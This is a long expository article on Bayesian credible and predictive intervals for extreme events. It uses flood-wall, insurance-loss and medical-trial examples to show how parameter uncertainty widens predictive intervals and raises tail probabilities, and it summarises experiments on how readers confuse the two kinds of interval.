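# Credible intervals and predictive intervals for extreme events

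## Parameters, future observations and rare events

Bayesian statisticians express uncertainty as probability, and they report it with two kinds of interval. A credible interval is a range that contains an unknown parameter, such as an average or a failure rate, with a stated probability. A predictive interval is a range that contains a future observation, such as the peak of next year's largest flood, with a stated probability. People easily confuse the two, and the mistake can be serious with extreme events, because planners estimate parameters from a short record but have to deal with whatever observations come next.

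Suppose an engineer must set the height of a flood wall at one point on a river and has the highest water level there for each of the past 50 years. Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025) consider 50 yearly values reasonably typical of studies of weather extremes, so they used that many in each simulated record in *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*.

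The engineer can use the record to estimate the average yearly maximum at this site and the true 100-year level, which is the height that the water has a 1% chance of exceeding in any one year. The engineer can also use it to predict next year's maximum.

The average and the 100-year level are fixed quantities, at least if the river's behaviour is not changing. The engineer does not know them, but could estimate both closely with another thousand years of records. Next year's maximum has not yet been determined, so even someone who knew both quantities exactly could only attach probabilities to the heights the water might reach. Yet the wall has to hold back the floods that actually occur, next year and in the years after.

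### Models, parameters and credible intervals

To get any of these answers from 50 numbers, the engineer needs a model, a mathematical description of how the numbers arise. Chatfield (1998) notes in *Prediction Intervals*, a guide to interval forecasting, that such a description is usually only approximate. For yearly maxima the model is a probability distribution, often one of the extreme-value distributions that theory supports using for the largest value in a block of data. The engineer treats each year's maximum as an independent draw from this distribution. The form of the distribution is assumed, but it contains unknown numbers, called parameters, that determine where most of the maxima lie, how widely they spread and how quickly the large ones become rare. Together the parameters are written θ. The engineer can calculate both the average maximum and the 100-year level from θ, so they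 are not additional unknowns.

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution π(θ), the probabilities given to the possible values of θ before the data come in. The prior may contain real knowledge, say from gauges on neighbouring rivers, or the analyst may choose it to be as neutral as possible. The data enter through the likelihood L(θ; data), which measures how probable the 50 recorded maxima would have been under each value of θ. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the total probability is one gives the posterior distribution:

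π(θ | data) = L(θ; data) π(θ) / ∫ L(θ; data) π(θ) dθ

A 95% credible interval for a parameter is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability. Many ranges satisfy this, and a common choice is the central one, which leaves 2.5% on either side. The same method gives a credible interval for any quantity that depends only on θ, such as the 100-year level. Plotting the intervals for the 10-year, 50-year, 500-year and other levels against return period gives a credible band. Each interval in the band is still for a fixed, unknown level.

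Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, give the example of a ten-metre submersible that has lost contact with its support ship. Its rescue hatch is exactly halfway along the hull, and two bubbles rise from random points along its length. The position of the hatch is the parameter. No bubble can surface more than five metres from the hatch, so if bubbles surface at 1 metre and 1.5 metres (measured along a line on the surface), the hatch could be anywhere from −3.5 to 6 metres. With a flat prior, the posterior is flat over that range, and the central 50% credible interval is its middle half, from about −1.1 to 3.6 metres. If the bubbles had surfaced at 0.5 and 9.5 metres, the hatch would be between 4.5 and 5.5 metres, and the 50% credible interval would be only half a metre long.

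The rescuers can also use the same data to predict where a third bubble will surface. Even in the lucky case, where they know the position of the hatch to within a metre, the next bubble may come from any point along ten metres of hull.

### Confidence intervals and the two schools

Many published intervals are frequentist confidence intervals. Frequentists use probability only for long-run frequencies and do not assign it to a fixed parameter. Morey and colleagues give the standard definition, which goes back to Jerzy Neyman in 1937: a 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over repeated samples, produces intervals containing the true value 95% of the time, whatever that value is. The 95% describes the procedure, not the probability that a particular interval contains the parameter. A 95% credible interval does have a 95% probability of containing the parameter, but only given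 the prior and the model.

The submersible example shows how much confidence intervals and credible intervals can differ. The interval between the two bubbles is a valid 50% confidence interval because the bubbles rise on opposite sides of the hatch half the time. But when they surface nine metres apart, the interval is certain to contain the hatch, and when they surface half a metre apart, it contains the hatch only about 5% of the time. In some simple problems, such as estimating the mean of a normal distribution with a neutral prior, confidence and credible intervals are identical, which may be part of why so many people mistake one for the other.

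Both schools also distinguish a parameter from a future observation. Chatfield reserves "confidence interval" for a fixed but unknown parameter and "prediction interval" for a future value, which is still a random variable when the forecast is made. MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, gives the frequentist definition, under which a 95% prediction interval must contain the future observation with probability at least 95% for every value of the parameter, counting chance variation in both the past sample and the new observation. However, Chatfield points out that some authors call an interval forecast a confidence interval, so readers cannot always tell from the label alone which quantity a range refers to.

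### The predictive distribution

For next year's maximum, y, the Bayesian answer is the predictive distribution:

p(y | data) = ∫ f(y | θ) π(θ | data) dθ

Here f(y | θ) is the model, the distribution of a yearly maximum when the parameters are θ, and π(θ | data) is the posterior. The formula takes the probability of the outcome y under each possible value of the parameters, weights it by the posterior probability of that value, and adds up the results. (For continuous quantities, read "probability density" for "probability".) This gives a distribution for y alone, which no longer depends on the parameters. Its full name is the posterior predictive distribution. *Simulating from the posterior predictive distribution*, a page in the manual for Stan, a programming language for Bayesian analysis, explains that it is "posterior" because it is conditional on the observed data and "predictive" because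 it is a distribution for new observations.

Analysts can rarely solve the integral by hand, but they can nearly always simulate it, which is also the easiest way to see what the formula means. Stan's *Sampling from the posterior predictive distribution* describes a two-step procedure in which the analyst draws a value of θ from the posterior, then draws an observation from the model with that value of θ. After many thousands of repetitions, the observations are a sample from the predictive distribution, and the range that holds the middle 95% of them is (up to simulation error) a 95% predictive interval. The manual calls the uncertainty in the parameter draw "estimation uncertainty" and that in the observation draw "sampling uncertainty".

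An analyst who draws θ without then generating observations can compute credible intervals but not predictive intervals. Generating every observation from a single best estimate of θ, rather than from draws of θ, is called plug-in prediction.

Some invented numbers make the arithmetic concrete. Suppose the engineer is considering a wall six metres high, and that the posterior leaves only three possibilities for the parameters:

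| Posterior probability | Yearly chance of water above six metres |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 20% | 3% |

Of 10,000 two-step draws, about 3,000 use the parameters in the top row and produce about 15 floods above the wall. Another 5,000 use the middle row and produce 50, and the remaining 2,000 use the bottom row and produce 60. The total is 125 floods, so the predictive probability that next year's water tops the wall is 1.25%. The formula gives the same figure directly, since 0.3 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 1% + 0.2 × 3% = 1.25%. A credible interval for the yearly chance would instead be a range of values from the right-hand column.

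Anyone reporting a predictive interval also has to say which observation it is for. Chatfield gives the example of a company that forecasts sales for each month of the coming year and computes a separate 95% interval for each. The probability that at least one month's sales fall outside their interval is much greater than 5%. The same issue applies to the wall, because it will stand for decades. If the engineer wants to predict the highest level of the next 50 years, in each simulation run she should draw one θ, use it to draw 50 yearly maxima, and keep the largest. She should use the same θ for all 50 years because the river has only one true set of parameters, even though their values are uncertain.

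### Exceedance probabilities and return periods

The upper tail of a distribution is its far end, where values are large and rare. To describe it, people who work with extremes use the exceedance probability, the probability that an observation is larger than a given level. They also turn the question round and ask which level has a given exceedance probability. Jewson and colleagues set out the usual terms. If F(y; θ) is the probability that a yearly maximum is no higher than y, then the return level q for an exceedance probability α solves

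F(q; θ) = 1 − α

and the return period is T = 1/α years. For α = 0.01 the return period is 100 years and q is the 100-year return level. Other definitions of the return period exist, but this one seems to be the most common in climate science. Since q depends only on θ and the chosen α, a return level is a quantity computed from parameters. An interval for it is therefore a credible interval (or a confidence interval), even though the level itself describes rare future floods.

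A "100-year flood" is a flood with a 1% chance of being exceeded in any given year, so such floods need not come a century apart. *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, an explainer by the US Geological Survey (USGS), traces the term to the 1960s, when the US government made this flood the basis of its National Flood Insurance Program. The name comes from the average spacing. A thousand years of records should contain about ten such floods, but some might come 15 years apart or less and others 150 years or more. Over 98 years on the Embarras River in Illinois, the gaps between floods larger than the 10-year flood ranged from 4 to 28 years and averaged about ten. The USGS now encourages people to state the yearly probability instead of the return period.

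The probability of a flood accumulates over the years. A house exactly at the 100-year level has a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%, of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage. Over a century the probability is 63%, so about one century in three passes without a 100-year flood. The probability that none of the engineer's 50 maxima exceeds the true 100-year level is 0.99⁵⁰, about 61%, so she probably has to estimate a level that the river never exceeded during her record.

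All of this assumes that every year is a draw from the same distribution. USGS lists reasons this assumption can fail, including paved ground, new reservoirs and shifts in climate, any of which can change the size of the 100-year flood.

A yearly probability of 1% is easier to interpret across many sites than at one. Jewson and colleagues imagine a government with 1,000 flood defences that fail independently, each designed to have a 1% probability of failing in a given year. If the probabilities are right, the government can expect an average of ten failures a year and budget for them.

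Published flood figures can mix these ideas, so it helps to check what an interval describes. For the Big Piney River in Missouri, USGS is "90-percent sure" that the flow of the 1% flood is between 36,600 and 56,400 cubic feet per second, or a river level of 20.6 to 22.85 feet. This range is for a return level, not for next year's peak. In most years, the peak will be lower than 20.6 feet. "90-percent sure" is how one would describe a credible interval, but if the range came from a confidence procedure, the 90% would be the procedure's long-run success rate.

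### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

Engineers call the two sources of uncertainty in a prediction aleatory and epistemic. Aleatory uncertainty (from *alea*, Latin for a die) is the chance variation that would remain even if the parameters were known exactly. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the parameters or the model itself. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, attribute aleatory uncertainty to the structure and its surroundings, where more data cannot reduce it, and epistemic uncertainty to the observer, who can reduce it by learning more. Wind load on a building involves both, because gusts vary by chance and engineers must estimate how they vary from a limited record. The estimate improves as the record grows.

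Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. On this definition, the same variation may be aleatory in one analyst's model and epistemic in another's, if the second analyst sees a way to explain it.

In the two-step draw, the draw of θ represents epistemic uncertainty about the parameters, and the draw of the observation represents aleatory uncertainty. Uncertainty about the form of the model is also epistemic, but the draws reflect it only if the analyst includes more than one model in the posterior.

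A calculation by Li and colleagues shows how both kinds of uncertainty affect a failure probability. A structure fails when the load on it exceeds its resistance. Resistance is normally distributed with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, load with mean 20 and standard deviation 4, and the two are independent. The probability of failure is then Φ(−30/√116), about 0.27%, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This figure includes only aleatory uncertainty, because it treats all four parameters as known. If the mean load were 25, the probability would be about 1.0%, nearly four times as high. When the parameters θ are uncertain, the failure probability is a function of θ and has its own posterior distribution, from which one can compute a credible interval. More measurements of load and resistance would narrow that interval but would not reduce the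 variation in load from storm to storm.

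## Why an interval for the next observation is wider

As data accumulate, a credible interval for an average narrows towards zero width, but a predictive interval for a single new observation narrows only to the width that chance variation alone would give it.

### Splitting the variance

Let Y be the next observation, and let m(θ) = E[Y | θ] be its average when the parameters are θ. Write M for the average of m(θ) over the posterior distribution, which is also the mean of the predictive distribution. The distance of Y from M then has two parts:

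Y − M = [Y − m(θ)] + [m(θ) − M]

The variance of Y is the average of the square of this distance. Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each bracket plus twice their product. The product averages to zero, because for any fixed θ the second bracket is a constant and the first averages to zero. That leaves

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | θ)] + Var(E[Y | θ])

where every average is taken given the data. The term E[Var(Y | θ)] is the chance variation of an observation around its mean, averaged over the possible parameters. The term Var(E[Y | θ]) is the posterior variance of the mean itself, and it is the only one that a credible interval for the mean reflects. In the two-step simulation, the uncertainty in the mean comes from the draw of θ, and the chance variation comes from the draw of the observation.

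With independent observations, the posterior variance of the mean usually falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations. As n grows, the chance variation settles at the true variance of the observed quantity rather than at zero. The engineer can lower it only by changing the model, for example by adding a rainfall forecast that explains some of the variation between years. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen treat aleatory uncertainty as dependent on the model in this sense.

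The split requires a finite variance. Some heavy-tailed distributions fitted to floods and insurance losses do not have one, but analysts can still compute intervals from them.

### The normal case

A clear example is a set of n measurements from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and unknown standard deviation σ. The sample mean is x̄, the sample standard deviation is s, and the prior is the usual neutral one, with density proportional to 1/σ.

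If the analyst knew σ, her posterior for μ would be a normal distribution centred on x̄ with variance σ²/n. The next observation is μ plus an independent deviation with variance σ², so its predictive variance would be σ² + σ²/n, which is the split again. Since she does not know σ, she averages over its posterior too. This turns both normal distributions into Student's t distributions with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which have heavier tails than the normal but approach it as n grows. The two 95% intervals are

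mean: x̄ ± t·s/√n

next observation: x̄ ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n)

Here t is the 97.5th percentile of the t distribution, and it is the same number in both formulas. It therefore cancels when one width is divided by the other, and the ratio is exactly √(n + 1). (The frequentist confidence and prediction intervals for this problem have the same formulas.)

The table below shows the results for s = 10. The last column gives the probability that the next observation falls inside the 95% interval for the mean.

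| n | Half-width for the mean | Half-width for the next observation | Ratio | Next observation falls in the interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.2 | 23.7 | 3.3 | 49% |
| 50 | 2.8 | 20.3 | 7.1 | 22% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 19.9 | 10.0 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 19.6 | 100.0 | 1.6% |

Increasing the number of measurements from 100 to 10,000 makes the interval for the mean ten times narrower, but it makes the predictive interval less than 2% narrower. As a study estimates the mean more precisely, using the interval for the mean to predict the next measurement therefore becomes a more serious mistake. The prediction will be wrong about half the time with 10 measurements and almost always with 10,000.

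The same is true in medicine, where the next observation is often a patient. *A Pragmatic Framework for Bayesian Utility Magnitude-Based Decisions* (2025) gives the example of a trial with a seemingly conclusive average benefit of 0.25 and confidence limits of ±0.01. If individual responses have a standard deviation of 0.50, zero is only half a standard deviation below the average. The treatment then makes 31% of all patients worse off and substantially harms 18% of all patients. The interval for the average does not show this variation, so the paper recommends also reporting a prediction interval for a randomly chosen person.

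A similar problem arises when researchers pool many trials in a meta-analysis, with whole trials in place of single observations, because the true effect may differ from trial to trial. If it differs a lot, the confidence interval for the average effect "has little chance of capturing the effect of a future treatment", according to *Meta-Analysis with Untrusted Data* (2024).

### Averages and maxima of several observations

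Sometimes the quantity to predict is the average of several new observations. For the average of m of them, the normal formula becomes

x̄ ± t·s·√(1/n + 1/m)

*Introducing prediction intervals for sample means* (Contini, Spence and Stanley, 2024) gives the example of a fictitious laboratory that measures a substance in the blood of 100 randomly chosen adults. The mean is 80 parts per million and the sample variance is 225 (s = 15). The laboratory plans to test another 200 adults six months later and wants to know what average to expect if nothing has changed. The variance of the first mean is 225/100 = 2.25 and that of the second is 225/200 = 1.125. Their sum is 3.375, and its square root is about 1.84. Multiplying this by t = 1.98 gives the margin on either side of 80, so the 95% prediction interval runs from 76.35 to 83.65.

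From the same data, the interval for the population mean runs from 77.0 to 83.0, and the predictive interval for one new adult runs from 50.1 to 109.9. The predictive interval for the average of 200 new people is much closer to the interval for the mean. As the number of people averaged, m, grows, the predictive interval keeps shrinking towards the interval for the mean but never becomes narrower than it, because any error in the sample mean x̄ affects the predictions for all of them. Similarly, an insurer that pools thousands of similar policies averages out most of the chance variation between them but does not reduce the error in the estimated mean they share.

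A confidence interval for a mean is too narrow to predict even the mean of a second sample. If both samples are large and the same size, the second mean falls inside the first sample's 95% confidence interval only about 83% of the time. Contini and colleagues cite simulations in which this capture rate is typically well below 95% and varies greatly from one research setting to another. They note that their own interval assumes both samples are random draws from one population and makes no allowance for measurement error. A river that has changed since its gauge was installed would violate the assumption of a single population.

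The predictive interval for the largest of several observations has a higher upper limit than the interval for a single observation. In the normal case with s = 10 and a record long enough that the parameters are practically certain, each new observation has a 2.5% chance of exceeding the upper limit, which is 19.6 above the mean. Over 50 new observations, the chance that at least one exceeds it is 1 − 0.975⁵⁰, or 72%. To keep the chance at 2.5% for the largest of the 50, the limit would have to be about 33 above the mean. A designer who wants a wall to last 50 years therefore needs the predictive interval for the largest observation in those 50 years, rather than the interval for a single year.

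### Tolerance intervals

A tolerance interval is a range that contains at least a stated share of the whole distribution, with a stated probability. It sounds like a predictive interval but has to meet a stricter requirement. A 95% predictive interval contains 95% of the distribution on average over the posterior. It might contain only 88% if the true standard deviation is larger than the sample estimate, or 98% if the true value is smaller. With a 95% tolerance interval for 95% of the distribution, the analyst is 95% sure that it contains at least 95% of the distribution.

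The extra assurance makes this tolerance interval wider than the predictive interval. In the normal example with s = 10 and n = 100, its half-width from standard tables is 22.3, compared with 19.9 for the predictive interval. When n = 10, the half-widths are 33.8 and 23.7. Both approach 19.6 as n grows.

The upper end of a credible interval for a return level is also a one-sided tolerance limit. Suppose an engineer wants a height that she is 95% sure will be above at least 99% of yearly maxima. The 100-year return level is the height that exactly 99% of yearly maxima stay below, so she needs a height that is above the 100-year level with 95% posterior probability. That height is the upper end of a central 90% credible interval for the 100-year level. It is a limit on where most future yearly maxima will fall, which is different from a prediction of where next year's maximum will fall.

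### When the predictive interval is not wider

The variance split compares an observation with its own mean, so it does not limit the width of a credible interval for a return level, which is a quantile rather than a mean.

An invented case shows how wide it can get. Yearly maxima often follow, at least approximately, a generalised extreme-value distribution, for which the probability that a maximum is no higher than y is

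F(y) = exp{−[1 + ξ(y − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

Here μ and σ set the location and scale, and the shape parameter ξ determines how heavy the upper tail is. If ξ is negative, the maxima have an upper limit, and at ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp{−exp[−(y − μ)/σ]}. Suppose the engineer knows μ is 3 metres and σ is 0.5 metres, but thinks ξ is equally likely to be −0.2, 0 or 0.2.

| Shape ξ | Level exceeded in 2.5% of years | 10,000-year level |
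|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 4.3 m | 5.1 m |
| 0 | 4.8 m | 7.6 m |
| 0.2 | 5.7 m | 16.3 m |

A 95% credible interval for the 10,000-year level has to include all three values in the last column, since leaving one out would lose a third of the probability. It runs from 5.1 to 16.3 metres, so it is more than 11 metres wide. The 95% predictive interval for next year's maximum, averaged over the three shapes, runs from about 2.34 to 4.95 metres and is only 2.6 metres wide. The two intervals do not overlap. The engineer can predict an ordinary year fairly well whichever shape is right, but the three shapes give very different 10,000-year levels.

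Yes-or-no events are another exception, because a single outcome can be likely enough to make up the whole predictive set. In the earlier example of the six-metre wall, the yearly chance of water over the top was 0.5%, 1% or 3%, and the predictive probability was 1.25%. "No flood over the wall next year" therefore has a probability of 98.75% and forms a 95% predictive set by itself. That set has no width, while the credible interval for the yearly chance has some. The variance split still holds, with uncertainty about the yearly chance contributing only 0.00008 of the total predictive variance of about 0.0123. But the variance of a rare event comes mostly from the outcome that the 95% set leaves out, so the flood's probability is more useful than a 95% set to anyone worried about the flood.

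*Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) contains a medical example with the same structure. In a simulated trial of 50,000 people, a treatment cures 3%, harms 1% and does nothing for the other 96%. The estimated average effect is 0.0198, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0174 to 0.0223. This interval excludes zero, so the trial established that the treatment works on average. But the 95% prediction set for the effect on one person contains only zero, so the best prediction for any particular patient is that the treatment will make no difference. About 3.0% of the treated group and 1.0% of the control group had the outcome that the trial counted. The treatment can affect only people who would have that outcome either with treatment or without it, so at most about 4.1% of people can be affected, and the effect is zero for at least 95.9%.

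### How readers confuse the two intervals

Readers of scientific papers mostly see the narrower interval. A survey of physiology and pharmacology papers, *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist despite editorial advice*, found that about 80% of those with error bars used the standard error of the mean, s/√n. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* explains that bars of one standard error on each side are only a 68% confidence interval for the mean in a large sample, and that they can be tiny even when individual values vary widely.

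Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, tested how this affects readers. They asked people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to imagine a contest in which the player who slides a boulder farther over ice wins 250 "Ice Dollars". Participants could rent a special boulder, while their equally skilled opponent had to use a standard one. Slides averaged 100 metres with the standard boulder and 104 metres with the special one, both with a standard deviation of 15.3 metres. Renting the special boulder should therefore raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 57%, which is worth 17.5 Ice Dollars to someone who cares only about expected winnings.

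Some participants saw the two averages with 95% confidence intervals, which were based on 1,000 slides with each boulder and extended about one metre either way. Others saw 95% prediction intervals, which extended 30 metres either way. The prediction intervals were plug-in intervals of 1.96 standard deviations, which omit the factor √(1 + 1/1000), but this factor is too close to 1 to make a visible difference. The researchers recruited 2,400 people and analysed the answers of 1,743, after excluding those who had taken part in a pilot or failed an attention check.

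Participants who saw confidence intervals offered 80 Ice Dollars on average and thought they would win 86% of the time. Those who saw prediction intervals offered 50 and expected to win 67% of the time. The offers differed by 0.57 standard deviations and the estimated chances of winning by 1.29, which is very large for a change in the length of the error bars. Putting both kinds of information in the caption reduced these gaps to 0.36 and 0.40, so a correct caption seems to only partly offset a misleading chart.

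A second experiment recruited another 2,400 people, of whom 1,830 passed the attention check, and compared four displays: ordinary confidence intervals, confidence intervals with the vertical axis stretched to the range of individual slides, prediction intervals, and an animation that showed one random slide from each boulder at a time (a hypothetical outcome plot). The average offers were 88 Ice Dollars with ordinary confidence intervals, 70 with the stretched axis, 52 with prediction intervals and 49 with the animation. When the researchers made the special boulder much better, so that it won 76% of the time, people who saw prediction intervals or the animation judged it about right. People who saw confidence intervals still rated it too highly, and their estimated chance of winning was only three percentage points higher than for the weaker boulder.

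Participants in this experiment also distributed 100 balls over 20 bins to show where they expected 100 slides to end. Their averages were accurate with every display. For the smaller effect, the true standard deviation was 15.3 metres. The balls had a standard deviation of about 11 metres among participants who had seen confidence intervals, and about 17.5 among those who had seen prediction intervals or the animation. Participants who had seen confidence intervals therefore underestimated the variation, but they did not simply read the interval as the range of individual slides. That would have put nearly every ball within a metre of the average.

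Participants who saw prediction intervals still did poorly at the task, offering about three times what the weaker boulder was worth. The offer slider started at 250, which may have raised everyone's offers, but that cannot explain why they also overestimated the chance of winning.

Those participants were laypeople, but *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered randomised experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and tenure-track faculty. Participants saw the same findings with only the uncertainty in the estimate, only the variability of outcomes, or both. Many of these experts also overestimated treatment effects when they saw only the uncertainty in the estimate. Showing both made their judgements more accurate and, on average, did not seem to change their other impressions of the findings. The paper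 recommends plotting individual data points next to the statistical estimates.

Dean Eckles agrees that the experiments show a real confusion, but questions one of the measures. In *Confusions about inference prediction and probability of superiority* (2023), he points out that the "probability of superiority" is the chance that a random treated person does better than a random untreated person, which can differ from the chance that the treatment helps someone. In an example he takes from Hand (1992), three equally common types of people score 5, 1 and 3 without treatment and 0, 2 and 4 with it. The treatment helps two of the three types, yet a random treated person beats a random untreated one only a third of the time. Eckles also doubts that people choosing a treatment usually need to account for this kind of variability. The objection is weaker for the boulder game, where only winning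 a single contest mattered, and it does not affect the result with the balls, because that experiment measured beliefs about variability directly.

The confusion also appears in surveys that don't involve charts. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of more than 15,000 researchers, students and professionals. Common errors included reading a confidence interval as a range that probably contains the true parameter and reading it as a prediction of future outcomes. Replacing confidence intervals with credible intervals would make the first reading correct but not the second.

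The boulder experiments and the experiments with experts all concern the size of an effect, where readers misjudge ordinary outcomes. Neither team asked about rare disasters, and nobody seems to have published a repetition of their experiments with floods or storms. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) is closer in subject, since its participants played an electricity grid operator who must decide from a forecast whether to shut off power for public safety. But it tested ways to display statistical variability together with the forecasters' own confidence, not whether people misread an interval for a mean as a range of outcomes. The paper also cites earlier work with a similar task, in which different displays affected grid operators and non-experts in similar ways, although the operators tolerated much less risk.

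There is no experiment on floods yet, but *Data-driven recommendations for enhancing real-time natural hazard warnings, communication, and response* (2023) warns that people whose homes are within the margin of error may think they are safe if a map shows the 100-year flood level without its uncertainty. Showing the margin would help those households, but people living just above it might mistake the top of the range for the highest level the water can reach. Even if the top of the range were the true 100-year level, a house at that level would have a 26% chance of flooding during a 30-year mortgage.

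## How parameter uncertainty raises the probability of extremes

A 95% credible or predictive interval does not show how the 5% of probability outside its limits is spread out, and extreme events all fall within that 5%.

Two distributions can have the same 95% interval and still give very different probabilities for extremes. The middle 95% of a standard normal distribution runs from −1.96 to 1.96, as does that of a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom multiplied by about 0.62. Yet the probability of a value above 5 is about 0.0000003 under the normal distribution and 0.002 under the t. If these were distributions of yearly maxima, such a value would occur about once in 3.5 million years under the normal and once in 500 years under the t. A 99% interval would separate these two distributions, but other pairs share their 99% limits and differ further out. Anyone who needs the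 probability of an extreme therefore has to compute the exceedance probability at that level.

### Averaging the exceedance probability

If the parameters were known, the probability of exceeding a level x would be P(Y > x | θ). To get the predictive exceedance probability, add up the predictive density over all values above x and swap the order of the two integrals:

P(Y > x | data) = ∫ P(Y > x | θ) π(θ | data) dθ

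The predictive exceedance probability is therefore the posterior mean of the exceedance probability. The 1.25% chance of water over the six-metre wall was an example with three possible parameter values. The plug-in probability is P(Y > x | θ̂), where θ̂ is a single central estimate.

The plug-in and predictive probabilities of an extreme event can differ greatly. Suppose an engineer thinks the shape parameter of her flood distribution is equally likely to be −0.2, 0 or 0.2. If she plugs in the middle value, the 10,000-year level is 7.6 metres, which means the water has a 0.01% chance of exceeding that level each year. If the shape is −0.2, that probability is zero, because the water can never rise above 5.5 metres. If the shape is 0.2, it is 0.54%. The predictive probability is the average of the three, about 0.18%, and 98% of it comes from the heavy-tailed shape, 0.2. Under the predictive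 distribution, 7.6 metres therefore has a return period of roughly 550 years.

The errors in the two directions do not cancel, because an error in the safe direction can lower the probability by at most 0.01 percentage points, to zero, while an error in the other direction raises it by more than fifty times as much.

### Jensen's inequality

The general version of this argument is Jensen's inequality. A function g is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph lies on or above the graph. For a convex function, the average of g(θ) is at least as large as g at the average of θ.

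For an exponential distribution with rate λ, the exceedance probability is e^(−λx), which is convex in λ at every positive level x. For a normal distribution, the exceedance probability is convex in the mean at any level above the mean, and convex in the standard deviation at levels more than √2 (about 1.4) standard deviations above the mean. Between the mean and that threshold, uncertainty about the standard deviation slightly lowers the exceedance probability.

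The inequality therefore usually holds in the far tail, but not always. It compares the average exceedance probability with the probability at the parameter's posterior mean, and that point depends on how the analyst parameterizes the model. Describing the exponential distribution by its mean 1/λ instead of its rate λ makes the exceedance probability convex only at levels above twice the mean. A maximum likelihood estimate (the parameter value that makes the data most probable) may give yet another point.

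Northrop, Attalides and Jonathan (2016), in *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty*, give a similar explanation for ocean storms. With central parameter values, the probability that a year's highest waves stay below some very high level is already close to 1. No parameter value can push it above 1, so the values that give a smaller probability lower the average. They conclude that allowing for parameter uncertainty "tends to" raise the estimated probability of extreme events.

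### An example with ten observations

Suppose an insurer has records of ten losses that average $1 million, and models them as independent draws from an exponential distribution with unknown rate λ. With losses measured in millions of dollars, the model's mean loss is 1/λ, the ten losses add up to 10, and the likelihood is λ¹⁰e^(−10λ). Multiplying by the neutral prior 1/λ gives a posterior proportional to λ⁹e^(−10λ), a gamma distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.32. The 95% credible interval for λ runs from about 0.48 to 1.71, so the mean loss is probably between $0.6 million and $2.1 million.

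The predictive exceedance probability is

P(Y > x | data) = ∫ e^(−λx) · (10¹⁰/9!) λ⁹ e^(−10λ) dλ = (10/(10 + x))¹⁰ = (1 + x/10)⁻¹⁰

The integral is easy because multiplying by e^(−λx) only changes the 10 in the exponent to 10 + x, and the integral of λ⁹e^(−cλ) is 9!/c¹⁰. Jewson and colleagues give the same result as a formula for the level with predictive exceedance probability α, which is s(α^(−1/n) − 1) when n observations add up to s.

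The table compares this with the plug-in probability e^(−x), which treats λ as exactly 1. The last column gives the upper end of the 95% credible interval for the exceedance probability, calculated by setting λ to 0.48.

| Loss x ($ million) | Plug-in probability | Predictive probability | Ratio | Upper credible limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 1.05 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.073 | 1.5 | 0.24 |
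| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.017 | 2.6 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.00098 | 21.5 | 0.0083 |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 8,200 | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 50 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.6 × 10¹³ | 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Parameter uncertainty makes almost no difference to the probability of a loss around the average, but it raises the probability of a $10 million loss from about 1 in 22,000 (the plug-in probability) to 1 in 1,024 (the predictive probability).

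Most of the increase comes from a small part of the posterior. The integral weights each value of λ in proportion to λ⁹e^(−(10+x)λ), which gives a gamma distribution with mean 10/(10 + x). At x = 10 this mean is 0.5, which corresponds to a mean loss of $2 million. Values of λ below 0.48 have only 2.5% of the posterior probability, but they account for about half of the predictive probability of a loss above $10 million and more than 99.99% of the predictive probability of a loss above $50 million.

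The heavier tail in this example is not an artefact of the prior, because a frequentist can derive the same formula without one. Let S be the sum of ten past losses and Y the next loss. Changing λ rescales both by the same factor, so the distribution of Y/S does not depend on λ, and the probability that Y exceeds c times S is (1 + c)⁻¹⁰. Setting c = x/10 gives the formula above. This probability is a frequency over many repetitions, each with a new record and a new next loss, and simulations by Jewson and colleagues agree with the formula.

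### How thin tails become heavy

The function (1 + x/10)⁻¹⁰ is the exceedance probability of a Pareto-type distribution, so it falls as a power of x instead of exponentially. For large x, doubling x divides this probability by about 2¹⁰, or roughly 1,000. Under an exponential distribution, doubling x squares the probability, so one in a million becomes one in a trillion.

*Probabilistic Reliability with Info-Gap Uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, 2024) uses this pair of distributions to show where heavy tails can come from. A component's lifetime has an exponential distribution, and its failure rate λ has a gamma distribution. Both distributions have thin tails and finite moments (the averages of the variable, its square, its cube and so on). Averaging the lifetime distribution over the possible failure rates gives a Pareto distribution, whose higher moments are infinite. With ten observations and the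 prior 1/λ, only the tenth moment and above are infinite, so the predictive mean and variance still exist.

Ben-Haim suggests a mixture of populations as one reason for an uncertain rate. If components from different factories have different rates, the Pareto tail describes the actual lifetimes in a large mixed batch. The insurer's case is different because there is only one λ. If the model is right, the losses have an exponential tail, and the Pareto tail reflects the insurer's uncertainty about λ. More data would therefore thin the insurer's predictive tail but not the tail of lifetimes in the mixed batch.

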